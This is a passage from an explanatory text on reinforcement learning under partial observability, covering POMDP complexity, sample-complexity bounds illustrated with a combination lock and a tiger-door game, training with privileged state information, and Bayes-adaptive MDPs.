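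An agent can get around this by comparing whole plans. A plan for a few steps consists of a first action and, for each possible observation, a plan for the remaining steps. With three actions and two possible growls, there are 3 one-step plans, 3 × 3² = 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans, and more than 14 million four-step plans. The agent needs to keep only the plans that are best for at least one belief. In the two-door problem, only five of the 27 two-step plans qualify, and all five begin with listening. If the agent opened a door first, the tiger would move to a random door, and the agent would have only one step left to respond.

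Kaelbling and colleagues developed an algorithm that avoids building most of the useless plans, but it still became impractical for problems with more than about 15 states and 15 observations. An ordinary laptop can solve a 100-state MDP in well under a second. The limits they reported are from the 1990s, and approximate methods have since handled some POMDPs with millions of states. But slow computers and poor algorithms are only part of the reason for the gap.

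Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, compared MDPs whose states are fully observed with those whose states are partially observed. When the state is fully observed, an algorithm can find the best policy in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of calculations grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. This holds for a finite number of steps, for discounted rewards over an unlimited run, and for average rewards. They showed that when the state is partially observed, the problem with a finite number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time, but a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give polynomial-time algorithms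 for all of them, and few researchers expect to find one.

This comparison assumes that the problem's description lists every state and every probability, a condition that *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* also attaches to the polynomial-time result for MDPs. Chess doesn't meet this condition in practice, because its rules fit on a page but nobody could list all its positions. For the POMDP, the number of steps must also be at most polynomial in the length of the description, and the question is whether any policy, of any size, reaches a given expected reward. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers policies that must have a short description. Finding the best one then belongs to a lower complexity class, NP^PP, which researchers still consider very hard. Even calculating the expected reward of a given short policy is complete for PP, a class between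 NP and PSPACE.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that when a run has no fixed end, no algorithm can correctly determine for every POMDP whether some policy's value exceeds a given threshold. Their proof covers discounted, undiscounted and average rewards, as well as the goal of avoiding certain states. It builds on an older result about machines that read a string of symbols and change their internal state at random. No algorithm can always determine whether some string would make such a machine accept with a probability above a given threshold. If we treat the symbols as actions, this is a planning problem in which the agent must choose its whole sequence of actions without observing anything.

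Despite this result, the best value can still be approximated when rewards are discounted. In the two-door problem with γ = 0.95, no reward or penalty is larger than 100, so everything after step 238 can change the total by less than 0.01. An algorithm that plans 238 steps ahead therefore gets within 0.01 of the best value, and planning further ahead gets it closer still. But if the best value exactly equals the threshold, no approximation, however close, can settle whether it exceeds the threshold. The 1999 paper extended its undecidability results to approximation, but *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), by the same three researchers, limited that extension to undiscounted problems. Undecidability also doesn't rule out solving a particular POMDP, as the two-door problem shows.

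Designers often use approximations, and some of these give the agent no reason to gather information. Slade and colleagues describe one, QMDP, which accounts for the agent's uncertainty for one step and then assumes that the agent will see the state. It works well when no action could reduce the uncertainty. But if the agent at the wooden doors could also wait without penalty, QMDP would fail. It would use the glass-door value of 200 for everything after the first step, so at the start of a round it would value waiting at 0.95 × 200 = 190, listening at 189, and opening a door at 145. The agent would wait, learn nothing, and face the same choice again. It would wait forever and earn no reward, while opening at a lead of two is worth 19.4. Slade and colleagues compare QMDP with a search that simulates many possible futures from the current belief, including what the agent would perceive in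 them. Such a search can show that listening leads to more reward.

### Hidden from whom, and in which description

Whether a problem counts as partially observable also depends on how the designer defines the state. Suppose a ball in a video game moves along a line at a constant speed of one pixel per frame, and the current frame shows it at pixel 5. If it was at pixel 4 in the previous frame, it will be at 6 in the next one, and if it was at 6, it will be at 4. A single frame isn't a state because it doesn't show the ball's direction, which the agent needs to predict the next frame.

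A designer can define the state as the ball's position and velocity. The game is then partially observable for an agent that sees one frame at a time, because one frame does not show the velocity. Another designer can define the state of the same game, with the same screen, as the last two frames. If these show the ball at x₁ and then x₂, its next position is 2x₂ − x₁, so the two frames contain everything the agent needs and the game is fully observable. In 2013, DeepMind gave its Atari-playing program the last four frames for much the same reason.

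The sensors determine what the agent perceives, but they don't by themselves determine whether that amounts to the state. Adding recent observations doesn't always help as much as it does with the ball. In the two-door problem, no number of growls identifies the tiger's position for certain, and an agent with a short memory loses useful evidence. Suppose the agent remembers only the last two growls and opens a door as soon as they agree. If it hears a growl from the left and then two from the right, it opens the left door, although the right leads by only one. In a single round without discounting, this rule earns about 2.3 points on average, compared with 4.0 for waiting until one side leads by two.

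An agent can avoid this by remembering its whole history of actions and observations. If the designer defines the state as that history, the agent always observes the state, which already contains everything earlier that could improve its predictions. This makes every POMDP fully observable, including the two-door problem. The tiger is as hard to find as before, but its position is now part of the randomness in what happens when the agent opens a door, rather than part of the state.

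A history gets longer with every step, so an agent that treats histories as states never sees the same state twice in a run. An agent that learns by counting therefore gets very little data about each state. R-max, for example, would never try an action twice in the same state during a single run, so no action would become "known". If the environment restarts, short histories can recur, but long ones rarely would. The belief state avoids this problem by merging all histories that give the same predictions, as the two-door agent does when it keeps only the lead. But the agent needs T and O to merge histories this way. Without these rules, it can store its whole history but can't calculate which parts are safe to forget.

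## The four combinations and what each costs

An agent may or may not know the rules, and it may or may not see the state. That makes four combinations, and each has a familiar example.

| | State visible | State hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules known** | Chess | Solitaire |
| **Rules unknown** | A new video game | A robot in an unfamiliar building |

The examples of solitaire and the new video game come from Russell and Norvig. A chess player knows how every piece moves and sees the whole board. The robot doesn't know where the corridors lead, and its camera may not show which of several similar corridors it is in.

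Learning the dynamics doesn't reveal the state, and seeing the state doesn't teach the dynamics. A solitaire player who turns over all the cards sees the full state but learns no new rules. Reading the video game's manual teaches the player the rules but adds nothing to the screen. The robot needs both a position tracker to know where it is standing and a floor plan to know what is around the corner. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, 2018) separately lists uncertainty about the current state, uncertainty about the dynamics and uncertainty about the outcomes of actions.

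Not knowing the rules also makes it harder for the robot to work out the state, and not seeing the state makes it harder to learn the rules. A robot that could see the state could count the outcomes of its actions, as R-max does, and one that knew the rules could track the state by updating a belief. Without either, the robot may turn left, see a blank wall, and not know whether its wheels slipped or it was in a different corridor from the one it had in mind. *BADDr* (Katt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in this position as uncertain about which POMDP it is acting in. The agent needs a joint probability distribution over the rules and the current state.

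### Cases near the borders

The same game of solitaire can go in different columns, depending on how it is described. Suppose an ace, a king and a queen are still face down. One designer treats their order as a hidden part of the state, with six equally likely orders. The ace comes first in two of them, so the chance of turning it over first is 1/3. If the king comes up instead, the chance that the ace is next is 1/2. Another designer says the cards have no order, and that each turn draws one at random from those left. The chances are the same, and every full sequence of cards has probability 1/6 in both descriptions. Any policy therefore earns the same average score in both, so the same policy is best.

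In the second description, the state consists of the cards on view and the set of cards still to come. The player can work out that set, so the game is fully observable. This description also has far fewer states. With 21 face-down cards there are about 5 × 10¹⁹ possible orders, but only about two million sets of cards that might still be face down. The designer has merged all the orders that give the same predictions, much as the agent at the wooden doors reduces its history to a lead. The player knows the rules under either description, so solitaire moves to a different column but stays in the same row.

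Poker is harder to classify. The designer can't draw the opponent's hand at random at the end of a deal, because the opponent has already seen it and bet accordingly. The player also doesn't know the opponent's strategy, which isn't in the rule book.

Suppose the opponent has a strong hand half the time and always bets with it. With a weak hand, a cautious opponent bluffs one time in ten and a reckless one six times in ten. The player risks 1 chip to win 3 by calling a bet, so calling is profitable on average if the opponent's hand is weak more than 25% of the time. When the cautious opponent bets, the hand is weak 9% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the reckless one. The player should therefore fold against the cautious opponent and call against the reckless one.

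The opponent's hand is hidden state, and the player has to guess it again in every deal. The opponent's strategy affects what follows from the player's actions, so it is part of the dynamics. The player can learn a fixed strategy over many deals. But if the designer tells the player that the opponent is equally likely to be cautious or reckless, the opponent's type can become another hidden part of the state. The player then knows the transition function, which includes how each type acts. In the first deal, an opponent who bets has a 26% chance of holding a weak hand, so calling is just worthwhile.

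*Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) treats an opponent in this second way. A pursuer chases an evader that follows one of four fixed behaviours in each episode, and the choice of behaviour is a part of the state that the pursuer can't see. A real poker player rarely has a complete list of an opponent's possible strategies, let alone their probabilities, so for that player the opponent's strategy is better described as unknown dynamics.

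The same choice arises when rules change over time. If a door opens inwards on weekdays and outwards at weekends, the day helps to predict what pushing it will do, so by definition the day belongs in the state. Once the state includes the day, the transition function no longer changes. An agent that knows this pattern but has lost track of the day faces hidden state, while one that doesn't know what makes the door change, or how often, lacks part of the dynamics.

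In one version of this problem, called a *latent MDP*, each episode follows one of several sets of rules, chosen at random at the start, and the agent doesn't see which. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) classifies latent MDPs as a special kind of POMDP. It cites earlier work by Kwon and others showing that an agent may need very many episodes to learn a latent MDP, but that learning becomes easier if the agent finds out at the end of each episode which rules applied.

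### A lock with 20 steps

A combination lock shows how many extra trials the two kinds of ignorance require. The lock has 20 steps, and at each step the agent presses one of two buttons. One wrong press ruins the attempt, and the agent then has to start again. The state at each step is whether the attempt is intact or ruined. The code never changes, so it is part of the dynamics.

An agent that knows the code needs one attempt. It doesn't have to observe whether its presses so far are correct, because it knows it has pressed the right buttons.

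Now suppose the agent doesn't know the code but sees at once when an attempt is ruined. It learns the right button for one step from each failure, since there are only two buttons. After at most 20 failures it knows the whole code, so it needs at most 21 attempts. If the code is random, it will make 10 wrong guesses on average and so need an average of 11 attempts.

If the lock shows only whether it has opened at the end, a failure rules out just one code out of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. The agent may need that many attempts, and needs about half as many on average. At ten seconds per attempt, 21 attempts take three and a half minutes and 1,048,576 take 121 days. A faster computer wouldn't help, because a failed code gives no clue to which of the others is right. Making the lock one step longer adds one attempt to the maximum if ruin is visible, and doubles the maximum if it isn't.

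Hiding the state therefore adds no attempts here when the agent knows the code, and hiding the code adds at most 20 when the agent sees the state. Hiding both can add more than a million. The lock makes hidden state look less harmful than it usually is, because nothing in it happens by chance. In the game with the wooden doors, an agent that knew every rule still lost about nine-tenths of the game's value because it couldn't see the tiger.

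The figure of 21 also depends on the code staying the same. If the lock picked a new random code before every attempt, nothing the agent learned from one attempt would help with the next. Every attempt would succeed with probability 1/1,048,576, whether or not the agent could see ruin. Yet a designer could describe this lock completely in advance, with the code as a hidden part of the state, so the environment would count as known and the agent would have nothing to learn, even though it would nearly always fail.

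### When observations tell the agent enough

Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, proved that no clever search method can avoid this cost in general. For any learning algorithm, they show that there is a POMDP with K actions, H steps and 2H states on which the algorithm has at least a one-in-three chance of failing to find a policy within ε of the best, unless it runs more than

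$$c\,\frac{K^H}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where c is a constant. The lock also has 2H states, one intact and one ruined at each step. The factor of ε² matters if the right code raises the chance of a reward only slightly, because the agent then has to try each code many times to notice the difference. The result holds even if all transitions are deterministic and the agent starts with a list of K^H candidate value functions that includes the right one.

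An agent can face the same difficulty even if it observes a signal that looks useful at every step. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020) constructed a lock with two intact states and two ruined ones. The lock moves at random between the two states in each pair. Until the last step, the signal shows which state of the pair the lock is in, but not whether that pair is the intact or the ruined one. They proved that finding the code is equivalent to finding the one winning slot machine among A^(H−1), where A is the number of actions. They also split one of the signals at random into four, which gave the lock more possible observations than states but made it no easier, because the signals still didn't distinguish intact from ruined.

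The agent needs a signal that distinguishes the states. Liu and colleagues call a POMDP *weakly revealing* if it meets an exact version of this condition. The observation probabilities form a matrix with one column for each of the S states, and the S-th largest singular value of this matrix must be at least some α > 0 at every step. This value measures how far the matrix can shrink the difference between two mixtures of states. Jin and colleagues had already used the same condition.

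The condition refers to mixtures because telling individual states apart isn't enough. Suppose a light is always red in state 1, always green in state 2, and equally often red and green in state 3. The agent can eventually distinguish any two of these states. But if it is equally likely to be in state 1 or state 2, it sees red half the time, as in state 3. Liu and colleagues show that α can be above zero only if any two mixtures with no state in common produce different observation probabilities.

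If a lock has one intact and one ruined state, and a light after each press correctly shows with probability p whether the attempt is intact, then α = 2p − 1. A light as reliable as the growls in the two-door problem has p = 0.85 and α = 0.7. The agent can then learn the code one step at a time by repeating the part it already knows, trying one button for the next step 15 times, and taking a majority vote of the lights. This takes 300 attempts and finds the whole code with a probability of about 99%. If the light is right only 51% of the time, α is 0.02, and the same method needs about half a million attempts for the same confidence, which is no better than trying codes one by one. At p = 0.5, the light gives no information and α is zero.

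Liu and colleagues' general algorithm, OMLE, doesn't need to know that it is dealing with a lock:

1. It keeps every possible model of the POMDP that explains the data almost as well as the best one does.
2. It picks the model that promises the most reward.
3. It follows the best policy for that model for an episode.
4. It adds the result to its data and starts again.

This applies the kind of optimism R-max uses to whole models instead of counts. It needs a number of episodes polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps, and in 1/α and 1/ε. Some dependence on 1/α is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues prove that for some POMDPs every algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/(αH) or A^(H−1) episodes, whichever is smaller.

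The signal may also arrive late. If a perfectly reliable light comes on only after every fourth press, the agent has to search blocks of four presses, each with 16 possible sequences, and needs at most 5 × 15 + 1 = 76 attempts. With a light after every tenth press, it needs up to 2,047. In general, if the agent needs m consecutive observations to distinguish the states, Liu and colleagues give a bound that grows as a power of A^m and show that some problems require on the order of A^(m−1) episodes.

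These guarantees limit the number of episodes but not the computing time. OMLE has to find the best policy for each model it considers, and doing this for even one model is PSPACE-complete. A straightforward version would take time exponential in HS²A. Jin and colleagues have a second algorithm that is efficient in both episodes and computing time, but only if all transitions and the starting state are deterministic and the observation probabilities differ clearly between states. The lock with the noisy light meets these conditions. Once the agent has learned the lock's rules, it can work out the state from its own actions, so it doesn't need to plan over beliefs.

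*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes theorists' continuing search for favourable special cases. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025), the agent can choose to measure the state. If the rewards depend only on the state that a measurement would show, such an environment is weakly revealing over two steps with α = 1, so a polynomial number of episodes is enough. An agent at the lock could measure after each press to see whether the attempt was ruined, which would bring the maximum back to 21 attempts.

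Informative observations help less if someone else chose the actions. *Revealing After Overwriting* (2026) considers an agent that must estimate a new policy's value using only a record of past episodes. The agent knows that one of two models is correct, and the policy is worth ¼ in one and ¾ in the other. There are at most four states at each step, and a single observation reveals a good deal about the current state, but the number of recorded episodes needed to tell the models apart still grows exponentially with episode length. The past actions in this example depended on the history, so the result doesn't apply to every set of records. But it shows that the positive results from Jin, Liu and their colleagues depend partly on the agent being able to choose its own actions.

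### Seeing the state only in training

Designers can often show the agent more in training than it will see in use. A simulator contains the exact position of every object, even if the real robot will have only a camera. In a data centre, nobody knows how long a job will run until it has finished, but training on past jobs can include their running times.

*Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that acts without seeing the state but learns after each training episode which states it had been in. In the lock example, the agent would find out after each failure which press had ruined the attempt. It would again need at most 21 attempts and could then open the lock without seeing anything.

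Revealed states let the agent estimate both the transition and observation probabilities by counting. Lee and colleagues' algorithm, HOP-B, uses the same kind of bonus as UCBVI and adds a second one for rarely visited states, because the agent must visit a state to learn what it looks like. With X states and Y observations, it finds a policy within ε of the best after at most about

$$\frac{XYH^5 + XAH^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

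episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. No α appears in the formula, so this works even if the observations reveal nothing. The bound is very cautious, though. For the 20-step lock, with 40 states, two observations and ε = ½, it gives about a billion episodes, which is far more than trying every code. The advantage appears only in longer locks. At 40 steps, the formula gives about 67 billion, against 1.1 trillion codes.

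According to Lee and colleagues, seeing the states immediately, as a simulator allows, saves little more in theory, because the final policy still has to work from observations. At the lock, it would only let the agent abandon a ruined attempt sooner. Seeing the states in training also doesn't remove the computational problem, because HOP-B assumes a planner that can solve any POMDP exactly.

Designers often avoid this planning problem by using *expert distillation*, in which they train an expert that sees the state and then train a student to copy the expert from observations alone. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) examines when this works, and the report's two main examples show it succeeding and failing.

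At the lock, the expert learns the code, and the student copies its presses and opens the lock without seeing its state. With the tiger, the expert sees where the treasure is and opens that door immediately. It never listens, so the student never learns to listen. The student can't see where the treasure is, so it learns only to open each door half the time, as the expert does. It loses 45 points per round on average, for a discounted total of −900 with γ = 0.95. A student that learned to listen until it had heard the tiger two more times on one side than the other would earn 19.4. The expert's policy is worth 200, but *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) notes that a student generally can't match a teacher that sees the state.

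Song and colleagues measure the risk by the *decodability error*, which is one minus the probability of the most likely state, averaged over histories. It is zero for someone who knows the lock's code and ½ at the start of a round with the tiger. They consider a student that has the correct beliefs, draws a state from them, and acts as the expert would in that state. They prove that if total rewards lie between 0 and 1, this student's loss is at most twice the sum of the decodability errors over the episode.

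Even when the error is low, an agent may do worse if it can't see the states in training. The 20 presses at the lock determine whether an attempt is ruined, but only someone who knows the code can tell. Song and colleagues cite a proof that an agent that never sees the states may still need on the order of A^L episodes, even if the last L observations and actions determine the state. Cai, Liu and Oikonomou (2024), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, found a condition of this kind under which distillation needs only a polynomial number of episodes and calculations.

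Song and colleagues also tested simulated walker, dog and humanoid bodies, with students that saw only the last three images. As they added more noise to the motors, copying an expert lost ground to learning directly from images. This fits their theory, because a few images can nearly determine the state when motion is predictable, but noise keeps adding uncertainty. Students sometimes did better when they copied an expert trained with more noise than their own task had. All the tasks involved walking or running, and none was designed to require an information-gathering action such as listening.

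Another method, *asymmetric actor-critic*, gives the state only to the critic, which predicts future reward and is needed only in training. The actor chooses actions from observations. A critic that sees only the state can give the actor biased estimates, because the expected reward also depends on what the agent has observed. With the tiger on the left, an agent that has heard two growls from the left is about to open the right door and gain 10 points, while one that has heard nothing still has to listen. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) reports that earlier researchers corrected this bias by giving the critic the history as well as the state. It also offers a mathematical reason why such critics can speed up learning, though only for a simple class of value functions.

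More information isn't always better for the critic. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025), critics that saw well-chosen parts of the state matched or outperformed critics that saw all of it. Training with extra information has also worked outside simulation. In *PriPG-RL* (2026), Amiri, Amiri and colleagues trained a policy with help from a planner that had an approximate model of the dynamics and extra information about the state. The policy then steered a real four-legged robot around obstacles without the planner.

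### The costs side by side

*The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) contrasts learning when the agent sees the state, which takes a polynomial number of trials, with learning when it doesn't, which can take an exponential number. The table below adds the two cases in which the agent knows the rules. It gives worst cases for a limited number of steps and assumes the designer can list all the states, which is impractical for chess.

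| Rules and state | Example | Computation to find the best policy | Trials needed to learn | Attempts at the 20-step lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, visible | Chess | Polynomial | None | 1 |
| Known, hidden | Solitaire | PSPACE-complete | None | 1 |
| Unknown, visible | New video game | Polynomial, once the agent has estimated the rules | Polynomial | At most 21 |
| Unknown, hidden | Robot in an unfamiliar building | At least as hard as with known rules | Exponential in the number of steps; polynomial if observations are informative enough or training reveals the states | Up to 1,048,576 |

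## Can unknown rules be treated as a hidden state?

A poker opponent's strategy belongs to the dynamics, but it became a hidden part of the state once the designer supplied a list of possible strategies and their probabilities. If a designer can always do this, an agent never really lacks the rules of its environment. It only fails to see part of its situation. The argument has three premises:

1. An agent that doesn't know the transition function can express its ignorance as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the transition functions that might be the true one.
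2. The designer can add the true transition function to the state, as a hidden part that never changes.
3. The enlarged problem has known dynamics.

If all three hold, an unknown MDP is a known POMDP.

To see how this works, give each candidate transition function a label θ, and let the enlarged state be the pair (s, θ). The enlarged transition function is then

$$T^+\big((s',\theta')\mid(s,\theta),a\big) = \begin{cases} T_\theta(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } \theta'=\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

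The designer can write down everything in this formula. The agent doesn't know θ, just as the agent at the wooden doors doesn't know where the tiger is. The agent observes s', and its starting belief combines the visible starting state with the prior over θ. Every element of the POMDP tuple is now defined. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) describes this as turning uncertainty about the dynamics into uncertainty about the current state of a larger problem.

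### Two levers

Suppose an agent sees two levers and a lamp. One lever leads to a room with a prize, worth 10 points, and the other to a room with a wreck, worth −100. The agent can always see which room it is in. The levers never change, but the agent doesn't know which is which, and it gives each possibility a probability of ½. It can also run a test, which takes away 1 point and lights one side of the lamp. Pulling a lever ends the round, and a repair crew clears away any wreck before the next one.

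Nothing in this *two-lever problem* is out of sight, and the only thing the agent lacks is the transition function. There are two candidates:

| Action | If the left lever leads to the prize | If the right lever leads to the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the left lever | Prize | Wreck |
| Pull the right lever | Wreck | Prize |
| Test | Lamp lights on the left (0.85) or right (0.15) | Lamp lights on the left (0.15) or right (0.85) |

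In the first round, this is the two-door problem under different names. The lamp is as reliable as the growls, a test loses as many points as listening, and the rewards are the same. The agent's beliefs therefore change in the same way, and the best rule is the same: test until one side leads by three, then pull that side's lever. This earns 5.16 points on average.

The two problems differ from the second round on. After each opening, the tiger moves to a random door, so what the agent knew about its position no longer helps. Over ten rounds, the agent averages 10 × 5.16 = 51.6 points. With the levers, the first pull shows the agent which lever leads to the prize, even if that pull leads to the wreck. The agent then earns 10 points in each of the other nine rounds, for an average total of 5.16 + 90 ≈ 95.2.

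Over ten rounds, an agent that knew everything would earn 100 points in either problem. Not knowing where the tiger is lowers the agent's score by 48.4 points, and not knowing how the levers work lowers it by 4.8. Over a hundred rounds, the loss grows to 484 points for the tiger but stays at 4.8 for the levers, because the tiger's location goes out of date after the agent finds it and the levers' rule does not.

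The difference also affects how much risk the agent should take. Suppose the rounds continue without limit and γ = 0.95. At the wooden doors, the agent should wait for a lead of two, which is worth 19.4 from the start out of a possible 200. At the levers, it should test once and pull the lever that the lamp indicates, although it has a 15% chance of finding the wreck. The pull itself is worth −6.5 points on average, but from the next step onwards the agent earns 10 points every time, which is worth 0.95 × 200 = 190. With the cost and delay of the test, the plan is worth

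$$-1 + 0.95 \times (-6.5 + 190) \approx 173.3$$

Pulling without a test is worth 145. Waiting for a lead of two is worth 169.2, because the extra tests delay everything that follows. The agent can risk a wreck because it takes the loss once and uses what it learns forever. This reasoning depends on the repair crew and fails if a wreck ends the game.

### Keeping count

The agent at the levers had to consider only two transition functions, but an agent that doesn't know how slippery a floor is has to consider every probability of slipping between 0 and 1. The usual prior for this case is the *Dirichlet distribution*, which spreads belief over all possible sets of outcome probabilities and is described by a few counts.

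For each state and action, the agent keeps one count for each possible next state. When it sees an outcome, it adds 1 to that outcome's count. It estimates an outcome's probability by dividing that outcome's count by the total. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (Cleynen, de Saporta and colleagues, 2025) notes that most work on the subject uses this count-based prior because the update is so simple.

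In the corridor example, walking reaches the room with a true probability of 0.8. An agent that knows nothing about the floor might start with a count of 1 for reaching the room and 1 for staying in the corridor. If four of its first five walks succeed, the counts become 5 and 2, and it estimates the chance of success at 5/7 ≈ 0.71. R-max would have used 0.8 after the same five walks. The starting counts pull the estimate towards ½, but their effect shrinks with more walks. After 80 successes in 100 walks, the estimate is 81/102 ≈ 0.79.

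The agent can also predict how its own estimate will change. With counts of 5 and 2, it has a 5/7 chance of succeeding and moving to 6 and 2, and a 2/7 chance of failing and moving to 5 and 3. A *Bayes-adaptive MDP* makes these predictions part of the planning problem. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, define its states as pairs (s, φ), called *hyperstates*, where s is the visible state and φ is the whole table of counts. The actions and rewards are those of the original MDP. The transition function is

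$$T'(s',\varphi'\mid s,\varphi,a) = \frac{\varphi(s,a,s')}{\sum_{s''}\varphi(s,a,s'')}$$

if φ' is the same table with 1 added to the count for (s, a, s'), and zero otherwise. The agent keeps the counts itself, so it always knows which hyperstate it is in. The Bayes-adaptive MDP is therefore fully observable. It is the belief MDP of the POMDP with the hidden θ, and its Bellman equation has the usual form:

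$$V^*(s,\varphi) = \max_a\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\frac{\varphi(s,a,s')}{\sum_{s''}\varphi(s,a,s'')}\,V^*(s',\varphi')\Big]$$

A machine with two buttons shows what this equation adds. The agent knows that one button pays a coin on 60% of presses. It has never tried the other, so it starts with counts of 1 for paying and 1 for not paying, which gives an estimated ½ chance of a coin on the first press.

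| Presses left | Coins expected from the familiar button alone | Coins expected from the best plan that starts with the new button |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.133 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.783 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.433 |

The agent should stay with the familiar button if it has three presses left, but try the new one if it has four. Trying the new button gives up a tenth of a coin on average on that press. If it pays, the estimate for it rises to 2/3 and the agent presses it again. If it doesn't pay, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the agent goes back to the familiar button. The agent needs no separate rule about when to explore, because the Bellman equation already includes the coins it could gain later by using what it learns.

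In a POMDP, information is useful only for getting more reward. Slade and colleagues point out that a POMDP can't penalise uncertainty itself. Loxley's maze explorer aims to learn as much as it can, so it is solving a belief MDP that doesn't come from any POMDP.

A designer can solve the Bayes-adaptive MDP before the agent takes a step, and Cleynen and colleagues stress that this phase happens entirely offline. The agent then starts with a policy that covers every possible table of counts. So the enlarged environment is known by the textbook definition, even though the original wasn't. But the agent still has to learn by trial. For the 20-step lock that shows nothing until the end, the best policy the designer can work out in advance is to try the codes one after another.

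### When the state is hidden too

Ross, Pineau, Chaib-draa and Kreitmann extended the same construction to agents that know neither the rules nor the state. In their *Bayes-adaptive POMDP*, the agent uses counts for both transitions and observations, and it learns the model, tracks the state and plans at the same time.

An agent that can't see where it went doesn't know which count to raise. Suppose the agent in the corridor is blindfolded and has a sensor that correctly shows, 85% of the time, whether it has reached the room. It starts with counts of 1 and 1, tries to walk, and gets a reading of "room". The counts should now be 2 and 1 with probability 85%, or 1 and 2 with probability 15%, so the agent has to keep both tables and their probabilities. Its estimate of the chance that the next walk succeeds is 0.85 × 2/3 + 0.15 × 1/3 ≈ 0.62, compared with 0.67 if it had seen the room.

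Each further step can double the number of possible paths, so after ten steps there may be 1,024 of them. Some paths lead to the same table, but the number of distinct tables still grows quickly. Katt and colleagues regard Bayesian reinforcement learning as a principled way to handle both state estimation and exploration, but one that scales poorly. They designed BADDr to address this.

### An old idea

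Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, credit the earliest formulation of this reduction to Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba, who in 1959 described a decision-maker whose actions change both the world and its own model of the world. Shortly afterwards, the Soviet control engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced *dual control*, in which a control signal has to steer the system and reveal how it responds at the same time. In a 1967 book, J. J. Martin worked out the mathematics for Markov chains with unknown transition probabilities. The name "Bayes-adaptive" comes from *Optimal learning* (Duff, 2002), a doctoral thesis on how to compute policies for these problems.

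Karl Åström's classic paper on controlling a process whose state is only partly observed was published in 1965, so treating unknown rules as part of the state is at least as old as the modern theory of POMDPs.

Russell and Norvig also appear to treat unknown rules as a hidden state in the reinforcement learning chapter of their textbook's fourth edition. They call the resulting problem an *exploration POMDP*, and its belief states are distributions over possible models of the environment. If so, the textbook that separates "known" from "observable" also explains how to treat an unknown environment as a partially observable one. This is consistent because the definitions classify what an agent has been told, while the exploration POMDP is a way to calculate how it should act given what it hasn't been told.

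### When the prior leaves out the truth

The argument requires the agent to have a prior that gives the true transition function some probability. Arumugam and Singh explicitly assume that the agent knows a finite list of MDPs that includes the true one. If a possibility starts with probability zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero, however much experience the agent gains.

Suppose the lamp at the levers is wired backwards, so that it indicates the prize only 15% of the time, and the agent's prior excludes this possibility. When one side leads by three, the agent calculates a 0.5% risk of a wreck, but the true risk is 99.5%. It loses 103.6 points on average in the first round, including the points deducted for tests. It then earns a total of 90 in the other nine rounds because it has seen where a lever leads, and finishes with about −13.6 instead of 95.2.

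Assigning a 1% prior probability to the lamp being miswired would barely help. Repeated lights on the left are just as likely from a miswired lamp with the prize on the right as from a working lamp with the prize on the left, so more tests can't reveal the fault, and the agent would still pull the wrong lever first. Including the truth in a prior doesn't prevent a mistake if the agent can only discover the truth by making that mistake.

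An agent that starts with a low prior probability for the true model can lose a lot of reward even if it eventually learns. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues cite a result on *Thompson sampling*, an algorithm that draws one model at random from its current beliefs and acts as if that model were true. With two actions and two candidate models, its regret over n steps can grow like √(n/p), where p is a small prior probability of the true model. If p is large, the regret grows like √((1−p)n). Ignoring constants, the regret over 10,000 steps is 1,000 points for p = 0.01 and 10 points for p = 0.99.

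A prior can be useful without being exactly right. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014) tests this with a public dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, each described by 22 features such as colour and odour. The agent sees one mushroom at a time and can eat it or ignore it. Eating an edible mushroom earns 5 points, and eating a poisonous one loses 15. About 52% are edible, so an agent that ate everything would lose roughly 4.6 points per mushroom. The agent's prior assumed that mushrooms come in an unknown number of clusters with similar features, which isn't how the dataset arose. The agent still earned a positive return, starting with no data. Unlike the prior about the lamp, this one allowed for many kinds of structure, so it could fit the mushrooms fairly well even though it was wrong.

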